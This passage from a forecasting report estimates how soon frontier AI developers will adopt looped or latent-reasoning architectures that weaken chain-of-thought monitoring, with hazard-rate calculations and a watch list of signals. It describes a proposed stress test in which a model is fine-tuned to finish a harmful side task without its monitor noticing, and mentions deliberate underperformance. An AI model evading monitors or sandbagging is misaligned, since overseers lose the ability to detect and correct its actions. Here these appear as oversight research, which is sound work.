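Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They studied Coconut and a similar design, CODI, which both use six hidden steps in place of text. For each step, they listed the ten words or numbers closest to the hidden state. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The lists for successive steps contained 30, then 40, then the total, 70. Where the hidden steps mattered, the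 researchers recovered a complete expected solution in 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model.

Researchers also developed a way to find and verify a line of reasoning without knowing the solution in advance. It worked for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This seriously limits its use for oversight, because a monitor most needs to understand a model when something has gone wrong.

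The results also come from easy conditions. The models had at most about a billion parameters, solved short arithmetic problems, and learned their hidden steps from written solutions, so the steps unsurprisingly resemble those solutions. A frontier model trained by reinforcement learning could develop hidden steps that don't correspond to anything a person would write.

On two logic tests, the latent reasoning models hardly needed their hidden steps. Skipping those steps almost never changed the answer, and a model that had the same training but answered immediately did about as well. On arithmetic, written reasoning remained more accurate. These results make current latent reasoning less dangerous than its reputation suggests, and they give developers a commercial reason to delay adopting it.

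If the optimists are right, adoption would speed up, because developers could move reasoning out of text and still claim to follow the Forum's norm. The danger is that they might base that claim on results from small models.

### When one developer seems to have crossed the line

A voluntary norm depends on what companies believe about each other. Suppose a developer gains b from looping, loses c because its own staff can read less, and suffers a penalty r to its reputation if it is the only one. The penalty shrinks as others join in, so if a is the share of rivals it believes are still abstaining, it adopts when

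b > c + r × a

With b = 5, c = 2 and r = 6, looping isn't worthwhile for a developer while everyone abstains, because c + r = 8, which exceeds b. It becomes worthwhile once the developer believes that more than half of its rivals have adopted it. That belief can be enough even if it is false and the technique hasn't changed. Pachocki's warning about a race started by confused reporting describes the same mechanism.

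For latent feedback that replaces most of the text, c might be 7, and a developer would be worse off adopting it even if every rival already had. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer's own need for the text should last longer than an industry norm. That need discourages adoption only while b stays below c. A large gain in performance could raise b above c, or a good substitute for reading the text could lower c below b.

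The reaction to the Astra report suggests that the penalty r is more than zero, at least for OpenAI, whose chief scientist published a bound on depth within hours. But because of that bound, any competitor can now build a model twice as deep as GPT-4 and say that it has gone no further than OpenAI. The penalty also differs between companies, since Z.ai itself announced the loops in GLM-5.4 and presented them as an advantage.

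Safety concerns will probably delay limited looping by months rather than years, mostly at developers that have made public commitments about monitorability. These concerns could delay latent feedback for much longer. Another incident like the Hugging Face break-in would strengthen them, especially if investigators found that the agents' written reasoning no longer explained the agents' actions.

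## Estimating how fast and how far adoption will go

The speed at which earlier techniques spread gives a rough estimate of how fast adoption will go, and costs, safety concerns and secrecy are reasons to raise or lower it. Several numbers in the calculation are judgements, because there are too few cases to measure them. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the probabilities.

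### The slow stage and the fast stage

A technique first has to reach one frontier developer and then spread to that developer's rivals. The table gives both intervals in years, up to early December 2026.

| Technique | First paper to first frontier use | First frontier use to use by most frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 6.2 (reported) or 7.1 (confirmed) | 1.8 (reported) or 1.2 (confirmed) |
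| Speculative decoding | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| 8-bit numbers | 5 to 6 | Unknown |
| Linear attention | About 4 | Not reached after 0.4 |
| Recurrent depth | 8.1 (reported) | Not reached after 0.3 |
| Early exit | No known use after about 6 | |
| Text diffusion | No known use after about 5 | |
| Latent feedback | No known use after 2 | |

The first stage took four to eight years, and the second took less than two in both cases where it can be dated. If The Information's report about Astra is right, looping is in the second stage. Latent feedback is still in the first, so the two need separate forecasts.

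### A yearly rate from a handful of cases

A hazard rate is the chance per year that someone adopts a technique, given that nobody has yet. If the rate h stays constant, then

chance of adoption within t years = 1 − e^(−h × t)

The simplest estimate of h divides the number of adoptions by the number of years in which an adoption could have happened. Early exit has no known frontier use, but its six years still belong in the total, because they are six years in which nobody adopted it. With so few cases, a Bayesian estimate is safer. It starts from a guess and lets the data outweigh it:

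h = (1 + adoptions) ÷ (5 + years observed)

The 1 and the 5 stand for a starting guess of one adoption in five years, with the weight of a single case.

For the first stage, the five adopted techniques took a total of about 29.9 years to be adopted, including 5.5 for 8-bit numbers. The three that nobody has adopted add 13 years. That gives h = 6 ÷ 47.9, or 0.125 a year. Leaving them out would raise h to 0.17.

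Even 0.125 may be too high, because all eight techniques are well known. Narang and colleagues' 2021 retest included five other ideas that beat the standard transformer but have no known frontier use. Including their combined 29 years lowers the rate to 0.08. Counting from the first large-scale demonstration instead gives about 0.29 for the four techniques whose demonstrations can be dated, but this leaves out every technique that stalled after its demonstration. A starting rate of 0.125 is a reasonable compromise.

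The second stage offers more data if each developer counts separately. After GPT-4, three of the four other developers on the earlier list took up mixture of experts, after 0.9, 1.8 and 2.1 years. Anthropic's use is still unknown after 3.7. For speculative decoding, Google and DeepSeek share the starting date, Meta followed after 0.7 years, and OpenAI and Anthropic remain unknown after two. That makes four adoptions in 13.2 developer-years:

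h = (1 + 4) ÷ (5 + 13.2) ≈ 0.275 a year for each developer

A developer that hasn't adopted the technique therefore has about a 24% chance of doing so in the next year. The 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.09 to 0.56, so the data are consistent with either slow or rapid adoption.

### Adjusting for what is different this time

The multipliers in the table are the author's own. The first column of rates gives the yearly chance that one more developer adopts looping, and the second gives the yearly chance that any frontier developer first uses latent feedback.

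| Step | Looping, per developer | Latent feedback, first frontier use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.275 | 0.125 |
| Cost advantage | × 0.7 = 0.19 | × 0.8 = 0.10 |
| Difficulty of undoing it | × 0.9 = 0.17 | × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Safety restraint | × 0.8 = 0.14 | × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| AI-assisted research | × 1.3 = 0.18 | × 1.5 = 0.06 |
| Extra secrecy | × 0.8 = 0.14 | × 0.8 = 0.05 |

**Cost advantage.** Looping saves much less than mixture of experts did, and LoopTitan disputes whether it saves anything. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes an estimate that running a block twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. By that estimate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion, which is a useful saving but not one a developer needs.

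Latent feedback may offer more, but it makes training more expensive and interferes with speculative decoding. The added training expense shrinks as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the budget. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post from the research group Aether, estimates that developers until recently used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for later training. It infers from xAI's Grok 4 announcement that the two amounts had become roughly equal for that model.

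Looping is hard to undo, but this should lower its adoption estimate only slightly. Mixture of experts is just as hard to undo, yet it spread between developers at least as fast as speculative decoding, which is easy to undo. The reduction should be larger for latent feedback because it also complicates reinforcement learning.

The 0.8 for looping assumes that safety restraint would delay adoption by about five months, a fifth of the 25 months left until the end of 2028. The restraint is weak partly because nobody has agreed on a maximum depth. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* compares this to road traffic: "a speed limit without a number isn't a limit at all". Feedback that replaces text goes against the Frontier Model Forum's advice on any reading, so its rate is halved.

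AI can speed up only part of the work of adopting a new architecture. Suppose it takes 18 months to get from a decision to a release, with nine for research and engineering, six for the main training run and three for testing. If AI doubles the speed of research and engineering, the total falls to 13.5 months, which makes adoption 1.3 times as fast. Even if research and engineering took no time, adoption would be only twice as fast. Latent feedback has more unsolved problems, so research takes up a larger share of the time. If adopting it takes 24 months, 15 of them for research, the same doubling makes adoption nearly 1.5 times as fast.

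The doubling is a guess. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, reviewing their own forecasts, wrote that they wished they had better estimates of how much AI speeds up research. They had overestimated the speedup for early 2025, and they estimated that by late 2025 it had reached about the level they had forecast for the start of that year. Models have improved a great deal since then. But faster research also helps alternatives to looping, such as the newer optimizer that outperformed it in LoopTitan's experiments.

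**Extra secrecy.** The starting rates already include ordinary secrecy, because they count unknown use as no use. The further reduction accounts for the reaction to the Astra report, which gave developers a new reason not to disclose their use of loops. They already disclose little. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none publishes all four indicators it recommends.

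### The author's probabilities

These are the author's own estimates. They count confirmed or reported use that becomes public within a year of each deadline.

| Event | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| A second frontier developer uses recurrent depth | 70% | 85% |
| Most frontier developers use recurrent depth | 7% | 20% |
| A widely used model has more than ten times GPT-4's opaque serial depth | 8% | 18% |
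| Latent feedback replaces most written reasoning in a frontier model | 1% | 3% |

#### A second developer

The developers on the list are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Z.ai. Z.ai needs a separate estimate because it already uses loops, so the only doubt is whether one of its models will meet the frontier test. The author puts the chance of that at 45% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, counting successors to GLM-5.4.

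At a rate of 0.144 per year each over 1.07 years, there is a 54% chance that none of the other four developers adopts looping by the end of 2027. Multiplying this by the 55% chance that Z.ai doesn't qualify gives a 30% chance that none of the five qualifies, so the chance of a second developer is 70%. The same calculation gives 88% for the end of 2028.

However, developers don't decide independently, since they all learn from the same evidence about whether loops work. If every developer's rate is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.04, the results fall slightly, to 67% and 83%. Including developers outside the list would raise them. For example, *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Shen, 2026), a paper from Microsoft on such designs, was published 15 days after the date on Astra's system card. A paper is weak evidence that a product will follow, so it doesn't change the estimate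 much.

#### Most developers

A majority of the six means four. If OpenAI and Z.ai both count, two of the remaining four must also count; otherwise, three must. The estimated probability of a majority is 5% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2028 if the decisions are treated as independent, or 7% and 21% after allowing for shared evidence.

Mixture of experts reached a majority 1.8 years after GPT-4. If looping took as long, it would reach a majority in mid-2028. The estimate of 20% is lower than this precedent suggests, mainly because looping offers a smaller advantage and because three of the six developers would have to disclose that they use it or be found using it.

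Actual use could be much more common than public evidence suggests. The historical rate counts three unknown cases as non-adoption: Anthropic for mixture of experts, and OpenAI and Anthropic for speculative decoding. If half of these were adoptions, the starting rate would be about 0.40 instead of 0.275. Without the deduction for extra secrecy, the chance that most of the six use loops by the end of 2028 would be about 40%. The author would lower this to 35% because The Information's source could be wrong about Astra.

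#### Ten times GPT-4's depth

If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a model would need a chain of more than 1,000 layers between readable points to exceed ten times GPT-4's depth. With ordinary growth of 22% a year, depth would be about 3.2 times GPT-4's by the end of 2028 and wouldn't reach ten times until 2034. Sheffield and colleagues found a maximum of 17,000 operations in open reasoning models, and they would be surprised if any closed model today had more than twice that.

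Limited looping won't reach that depth either, since a 100-layer stack would have to run more than ten times. Looped models have had training problems at higher loop counts, and training time is also limited. *13 Arguments* points out that training runs rarely last more than six months and that a deeper model takes longer to process each batch. The deeper model therefore gets through fewer batches before the run has to end. Larger batches can make up for this only to a point.

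With latent feedback, though, 11 steps would be enough. The adjusted rate of 0.048 gives a 5% chance of feedback in a frontier model by the end of 2027 and 9% by the end of 2028. The author adds 3 and 9 percentage points for all other routes:

- A looped model could share one KV cache between passes, as *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes.
- A model could store memories as hidden states and read them back later. Sheffield and colleagues count the whole chain of such memories as opaque.
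- A model could update its own weights while it works on an answer, a method called test-time training. Sheffield and colleagues count this too, though they find it less worrying than Coconut's method.
- A diffusion model could carry lists of numbers between revisions. DiffusionGemma probably passes the tenfold mark already if those lists count as unreadable.

The event's definition includes the words "widely used" because of DiffusionGemma. A model counts as widely used if it is a frontier model or has at least ten million monthly users. If Google put a successor to DiffusionGemma into a mass-market product, the event could happen without any change to Google's flagship models.

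Oversight could suffer well before a model reaches this mark. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the no-CoT time horizon. Its author, who took part in that research, isn't very confident in the figure, and repeated layers probably help less than separate ones.

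#### Feedback in place of text

Level 3 requires a model to use at most half the usual amount of written reasoning. The author estimates a little over a one-in-four chance that a frontier model with feedback meets this threshold. The Temporal Residual, for one, did not come close to meeting it.

*13 Arguments* gives another reason to expect models to keep reasoning in text. Models learn from a huge stock of human writing in which people spell out their steps, and no comparable stock of hidden states exists. A commenter on the post adds that readable reasoning may also make models more capable. A model could reread its chain of thought, insert a correction where it went wrong, and train on the improved version.

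### What would move the estimates

The next table gives the probabilities for the end of 2028 with one assumption changed at a time. The first two columns of figures come from recalculating the rates, while the last two rely more on judgement.

| Assumption | Second developer | Most developers | Ten times GPT-4's depth | Feedback replaces text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 85% | 20% | 18% | 3% |
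| Looping brings large gains at frontier scale | 95% | 50% | 22% | 3% |
| Looping brings almost no gain | 55% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Safety concerns have no effect | 90% | 25% | 26% | 5% |
| Another incident produces a strong norm | 75% | 4% | 6% | Under 1% |
| AI speeds up research far more | 90% | 35% | 30% | 5% |
| OpenAI shows that Astra has no loops | 60% | 7% | 16% | 3% |

How much looping helps at frontier scale matters most for the majority question, where it can move the probability from 2% to 50%. The multiplier for cost advantage is 0.7 in the main estimate, 1.5 in the favourable case and 0.2 in the unfavourable one. Safety concerns matter most for the two deeper designs. A strong norm would cut the chance of tenfold depth by two-thirds, but it would have less effect on whether a second developer appears, because Z.ai has already publicly committed to loops.

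The statistical uncertainty is just as large. With every multiplier unchanged, the 95% interval for the starting rate gives a chance of between 3% and 47% that most developers use looping by the end of 2028. Changing the starting guess from one adoption in five years to one in two years gives 24%, and changing it to one in ten years gives 13%. Without Z.ai on the list, three of five developers would make a majority, and the probability would rise from 19% to 28%.

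The forecast for latent feedback is the most sensitive to which event we count the time to adoption from. Starting from the adoption rate of 0.29 a year, measured from large-scale demonstrations, would raise the chance of use in frontier models by the end of 2028 from 9% to about 20%. The chance that feedback replaces most of the reasoning text would rise to only about 6%.

### How earlier forecasts fared

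#### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional leading company adopts "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* explains that a model with neuralese could remember its thoughts, whereas today's models are like a person with short-term memory loss who has to write down every thought to avoid losing it.

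That description fits latent feedback much better than limited looping, which works within a single token. The forecast is still open unless limited looping counts, in which case the scenario's date was about six months too late.

According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* team has since reported that events were moving about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the 23 months from publication to March 2027 would stretch to about 35, moving the date to March 2028. This correction is crude, because the 65% summarises many predictions and is weak evidence about architecture. The scenario also concerns use inside a company, so the public might not learn of it for months. Even so, a 9% chance of known frontier use by the end of 2028 is a clear disagreement with *AI 2027*. The difference comes mostly from how slowly earlier techniques got through their first stage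 and from the allowance for safety restraint.

Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) had a median forecast of 19 June 2027 in August 2025, with a 25% chance of a release before 18 September 2026. It had only 13 forecasters. Astra came out two weeks before that September date, so if looping counted, the release would have been earlier than the median forecast but not surprisingly early. The question uses *AI 2027*'s term, which makes a narrow reading more natural. It also asks about "an AI model", not a frontier model, so a smaller release could resolve it, and its median isn't directly comparable with the estimates for frontier use.

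#### The market at 13%

In October 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 13% chance that the best AI model would be reasoning in hidden states by January 2026. The question had about 30 traders.

The market's wording covers looping. A model qualifies if it uses its weights to produce a hidden state, then applies the same weights to that state at least once more without writing a word in between. A model that mixes hidden and written reasoning also counts. The low price still looks right, because Astra arrived eight months after the deadline and no news report had linked an earlier leading model to loops.

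The market's 13% was less sceptical than it sounds. Under the hazard formula, a 13% chance over a quarter of a year implies a rate of 0.56 a year, or a 39% chance by the time Astra appeared. Traders may have thought the chance was lower, since a small market gives them little reason to push a low price down further.

A follow-up question on Manifold, with later deadlines, did better. In April 2026, traders put the probability at 39% for January 2027, 57% for January 2028 and 65% for January 2029. The question's creator had already agreed that a model with a recurrent block, such as Geiping and colleagues' design, would count. If the creator believes the report about Astra and judges that it was the best reasoning model when it came out, all three dates should resolve as "yes". That judgment is plausible, since Raschka called Astra probably the best model he had used, in an essay translated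 in Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. The report about Astra, however, relies on one anonymous source.

The hazard rate implied by those prices falls from about 0.7 a year in 2026 to 0.35 in 2027 and 0.2 in 2028. Traders seem to have thought that if the technique didn't arrive soon, it probably didn't work very well. The same reasoning applies to latent feedback, and a constant hazard rate leaves it out.

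A third question, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, stood at 86% in November 2025, with a deadline at the end of 2030. It requires a leading model with millions of users, but its guiding principle is only that people can't follow the model's thinking. Reasoning that mixes text with images or video would probably count, and so might garbled text from an ordinary transformer. Astra doesn't clearly qualify, because AISI could generally understand its reasoning. The high probability is consistent with a low estimate for latent feedback, because a change in architecture is only one of several ways to satisfy the question.

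#### The 13 arguments

*13 Arguments* gives six arguments for a move to neuralese and seven against. It defines neuralese as more than 10,000 heavy serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, without passing through text. This threshold is a tenth of Roger's. By the same count, a forward pass through the 94 layers of Qwen3-235B, probably the deepest open transformer of 2025 according to the post, takes 94 × 5 = 470 operations.

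Astra falls far short of either threshold. A 100-layer GPT-4 would take about 500 operations per pass, so a model within a factor of two of it takes at most 1,000. Qwen3-235B would need 22 passes to cross the lower threshold and 213 to cross the higher one.

The post quotes two prediction markets instead of giving its own probability. Roger's market put 47% on early transformative AI reasoning mainly in text, and another put 91% on transformers still leading language modelling by 2026. The post's author was slightly more optimistic than either market about transformers lasting. The second market was right, and Astra doesn't count against it because a looped transformer is still a transformer. Roger's question is still open.

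GLM-5.4 loops the middle layers of an otherwise familiar model, which undermines one of the post's arguments. The post reasoned that small changes to the transformer had failed to make recurrence work, so a successful design would probably have to look drastically different. The argument is still somewhat persuasive for latent feedback, since no frontier model is known to use it.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* disagrees with *AI 2027* and predicts that language models will still use a text-based chain of thought in 2027. Astra also fits this forecast, because it still writes a chain of thought.

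| Forecast | Probability or date | Does its wording cover Astra? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | March 2027 | Only on a loose reading | Open |
| Metaculus | Median June 2027 | Probably not | Open |
| Manifold, January 2026 deadline | 13% | Yes, but Astra came too late | Low price looks right |
| Manifold, January 2027 deadline | 39% | Yes, if the report is true | Probably "yes" |
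| Manifold, end of 2030 | 86% | Not clearly | Open |
| Roger's market, quoted in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* | 47% for text | No | Open |
| *My AI Predictions for 2027* | Text in 2027 | No | Holding |

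## Signals that would show it coming

A new architecture usually appears in research papers first, then in open software and open models, and only later in a frontier product. The watch list follows that order. Its levels and lead times are the author's judgements. The last four signals come from a finished model, so they are too late to warn about that model but can warn about its successors and rivals.

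| Signal | Where to look | Level that should change the forecast | Likely lead | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped and ordinary models compared at equal training compute | Research papers | A saving of 15% in runs of 10²³ operations, with an equally deep unlooped model for comparison | 12 to 24 months | Models matched only on parameters |
| Support in serving software and chip libraries | Release notes and code | Official support for variable passes or latent feedback | 3 to 12 months | One person's modified copy |
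| Passes in open-weight models | Configuration files and code | More than four passes, or any latent feedback, above 100 billion parameters | 2 to 12 months | Loops that an outsider added |
| Reasoning tokens at equal accuracy | Independent benchmarks | Under half the predecessor's tokens, with each token slower | 3 to 12 months for rivals | A better model that backtracks less |
| No-CoT ability against overall ability | System cards and outside tests | No-CoT time horizon doubles more often than the horizon with reasoning | 3 to 12 months for rivals | Contaminated tests, or tests that are too easy |
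| Wording of system cards | Dated copies of each card | Monitorability results disappear | 0 to 6 months for the next model | A section that moved or changed its name |
| Answers about depth | Interviews and public statements | A developer stops giving a bound it used to give | 0 to 6 months for the next model | Ordinary secrecy |

### Papers, software and open models

The threshold for papers is 100 times the training compute at which SMELT's saving is clearest. The comparison with an unlooped model matters because LoopTitan got a similar gain from adding ordinary layers.

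Most papers fall far short of this. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes carrying a model's final hidden state forward to every new token, but Zhang writes that the gains in reasoning, hardware efficiency and reinforcement learning "remain to be established". The paper therefore belongs in the log but shouldn't change any probability. Despite its title, the design counts as latent feedback, so sorting papers by title would put it in the wrong forecast.

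Serving software, which runs a finished model for many users at once, needs little new support for a fixed number of passes, so support for a variable number of passes would be a stronger signal. New chip libraries would matter mainly for latent feedback, because looping already runs well on existing chips.

An individual's project can look like this signal. Titus (2026) added loops to the released Qwen 4 model and gives instructions for running it on Apple computers and on vLLM, an open serving program. The project is no evidence of Alibaba's plans, although its headline, *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, sounds as if Alibaba had built the loops into the model.

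Anyone can count the passes in an open model. A quick way is to divide the number of layers with their own KV cache by the number with their own weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B has 44 layers with their own cache and 22 with their own weights, so it makes two passes. If passes share a cache, this shortcut fails, and the count has to come from the code.

### Evidence from finished models

Fewer reasoning tokens alone are weak evidence of looping, because more capable models tend to write less anyway. Looping should also make each token slower, which helps distinguish it from general improvement. In a controlled re-test, Titus found that the looped Qwen 4 matched the ordinary version on planning and bug-fixing with half the thinking tokens, but finished only about 9% sooner. If thinking took up nearly all the time, each token took about 0.91 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as long. Outsiders can measure token counts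 and speed for some closed models, though different chips or speculative decoding can also change the speed.

No-CoT ability normally grows slowly. Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days with METR's 182 days for software tasks that models complete with written reasoning, so the no-CoT horizon has doubled about half as often. Astra's jump on AISI's mathematics test was 3.1 doublings in under nine months, when even the horizon with reasoning would normally double at most 1.5 times. This is well past the level on the list, although contamination may have inflated the jump.

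A test can also become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks in Ward and colleagues' suite, and estimates of its horizon ranged from about 9 minutes to 2.5 hours depending on how researchers treated those benchmarks.

In April 2026, Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would report monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy. If OpenAI's system cards stopped including these results, either the company would have broken that promise or monitoring would have become less important to it. Both would be bad news for legibility, but neither would prove a change of architecture. Missing details about architecture are a weaker signal, because closed developers often leave them out. The data and training section of OpenAI's Astra card, for example, doesn't mention depth.

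Cards also change after publication. OpenAI renamed and rewrote part of Astra's card on 9 September, then corrected some health scores and added an appendix on 22 September. A forecaster who compares cards without reading the change log could mistake such an edit for a retreat.

Monitorability scores can also fall by chance. During one OpenAI training run, the score on a test of deliberate underperformance seemed to drop. Guan and colleagues found that the model was hardly underperforming by then, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect. They now use 60% of the samples to choose problems with a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. After about step 600, too few problems qualified under this rule to report a score.

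A developer's refusal to discuss its model's depth is almost no evidence of deeper looping if the developer has never given a figure. But Pachocki has said that the depth of OpenAI's models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so if OpenAI declined to say the same about its next major model, the estimated chance of deeper looping should rise.

### What was visible before Astra

| Sign | Date | Time before Astra's release |
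|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' 3.5-billion-parameter model | February 2025 | 19 months |
| Mixture-of-Recursions, compared at equal training compute | July 2025 | 14 months |
| Ouro, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens | October 2025 | 10 to 11 months |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B and Loopie | July 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| The Information's report | 1 September 2026 | 2 days |
| Token counts, no-CoT results and system card | 3 September 2026 | None |

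Papers and open models gave more than a year of warning that looping was becoming practical, but nothing in them pointed to OpenAI, and none reached the levels on the watch list. Mixture-of-Recursions stopped at 1.7 billion parameters, and SMELT appeared in the same month as Astra. OpenAI was reassuring in March 2026, when it described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", though it warned that this might not last.

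The list of signals would therefore have missed Astra, assuming the report about its loops is right. Lower thresholds would have caught it, but they would also have raised an alarm over Coconut in December 2024, and two years later no frontier model is known to use latent feedback. A large developer can run its own experiments and act on them before any public study supports the choice, so a quarter with no signals should lower the forecast only slightly. The list should be better at predicting whether looping spreads to other developers, because Astra and GLM-5.4 have already given them a reason to try it.

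### What Redwood asked companies to publish

Closed developers could supply much better signals. On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed that they publish three kinds of information.

The first signal is a regular, externally verified report on opaque serial depth. It would give the range across all near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and ideally the highest depth among models in real use. Redwood suggests stating depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated by the same method. For example, three times the depth of Gemma 3 27B is about 45,000 operations with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator, whereas Pachocki's bound can't be converted into a number because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's architecture.

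Companies could also report whether a new method raises no-CoT ability unusually fast. Redwood would measure this with ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. Suppose no-CoT scores have historically risen by half a point for every point of overall ability. If a new architecture adds 10 points overall and 12 without a chain of thought, the no-CoT gain is 7 points more than the trend predicts. This check can detect changes in training as well as architecture.

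The second request is for evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months and whenever a new method greatly increases depth. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings. In Redwood's sketch of a stress test, a model is given an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tries to finish both without a monitor noticing. Testers begin with a simple instruction, then improve the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Fine-tuning matters because a model that is only asked to evade the monitor might deliberately do badly.

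Third, each company would publish an architecture policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what test results would clear them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants to know roughly what share of research computing goes to risky designs and how many researchers work on them. For a closed developer, this information could be the earliest signal, because it would reveal the investment before there was a product to test.

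OpenAI already meets part of the second request. In April it promised regular monitorability results, and its November study covered architecture as one possible cause of the decline. Neither is a verified depth report or an architecture policy. It is unclear whether any developer has accepted Redwood's proposal, so a forecaster should record each company's response as unknown, not as a refusal.

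### Can embedded evaluators report architecture?

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes employee-like access for six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

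METR's staff at Anthropic can probably find out whether a model loops, if only by asking the engineers. At OpenAI, that depends on whether the agreed scope includes architecture. Publishing the answer is harder at both companies, because a developer would want to keep the number of passes from rivals. It isn't yet clear that either arrangement allows it.

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is developing its models is somewhat encouraging, whether or not embedded staff produced it. METR concluded that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. METR has also questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic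 Versus Anthropic*.

For a forecast about architecture, an evaluator's conclusion would be enough, even without the evidence behind it. For example, an evaluator could report that the deepest model in wide use has less than three times the opaque serial depth of a named open model, without revealing how many layers the deepest model has or which of them repeat. An evaluator's failure to mention loops shouldn't count as evidence that a model has none unless the evaluator says it checked for them.

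### A quarterly routine

A forecaster can go through the list in a day or two each quarter:

1. Save a dated copy of each listed developer's latest system card, read the change log and compare it with the previous copy.
2. Search for new papers on looping, recurrent depth and latent feedback. Record the training compute, what the researchers held equal and whether they included a deeper model without loops.
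3. Count the passes in new open models, and check the release notes of the main serving programs.
4. For each new frontier model, compare tokens and time per token with its predecessor at equal accuracy, and look for no-CoT results.
5. Label each developer's use of looping as confirmed, reported, inferred, unknown or ruled out, and note any new statement from an evaluator.
6. Update the probabilities, treating signals with a common cause as one piece of evidence.

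The last step prevents double counting. A stronger model may write less, do more without writing, and evade monitors better. All three signals would then have changed because the model is stronger, which might have nothing to do with its architecture.

### Updating the majority forecast

Suppose a study in early 2027 compares looped and ordinary models at 10²³ operations, includes a deeper model without loops, and finds that looping saves at least 15% of training compute. Before that result, the estimated chance that most frontier developers use recurrent depth by the end of 2028 is 20%. This estimate can be split into three cases by how much looping helps at frontier scale, using the adoption probabilities already estimated for large gains and for almost none. With the author's weights, the adoption probabilities for the three cases average 20%.

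| Gain from looping at frontier scale | Weight before | Chance of this result | Weight after | Chance that most developers adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 15% | 60% | 32% | 50% |
| Moderate | 60% | 30% | 64% | 20% |
| Almost none | 25% | 5% | 4% | 2% |

To get each new weight, multiply the old weight by the chance of the result, then divide by the total for all three rows:

total = 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.2825

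new weight for large gains = 0.09 ÷ 0.2825 = 32%

The updated forecast is 0.32 × 50% + 0.64 × 20% + 0.04 × 2%, or about 29%. If the study instead found a smaller saving or none, the same method would give about 17%. It is best to write down the chances in the third column before reading the study, because a result tends to look more predictable once it is known.

A disclosure would have a larger effect because it adds to the number of known users. Suppose that at the end of March 2027 an embedded evaluator confirms that one of Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta uses loops in a frontier model. If OpenAI and Z.ai both count, only one of the remaining three developers has to follow. If Z.ai doesn't qualify, two do. With the earlier adoption rate of 0.144 a year for each developer and a 60% chance that Z.ai qualifies, the probability of a majority by the end of 2028 is

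0.6 × 53% + 0.4 × 13% ≈ 37%

The same calculation gave 19% before the disclosure, so the evaluator's statement would raise the forecast about twice as much as the study.
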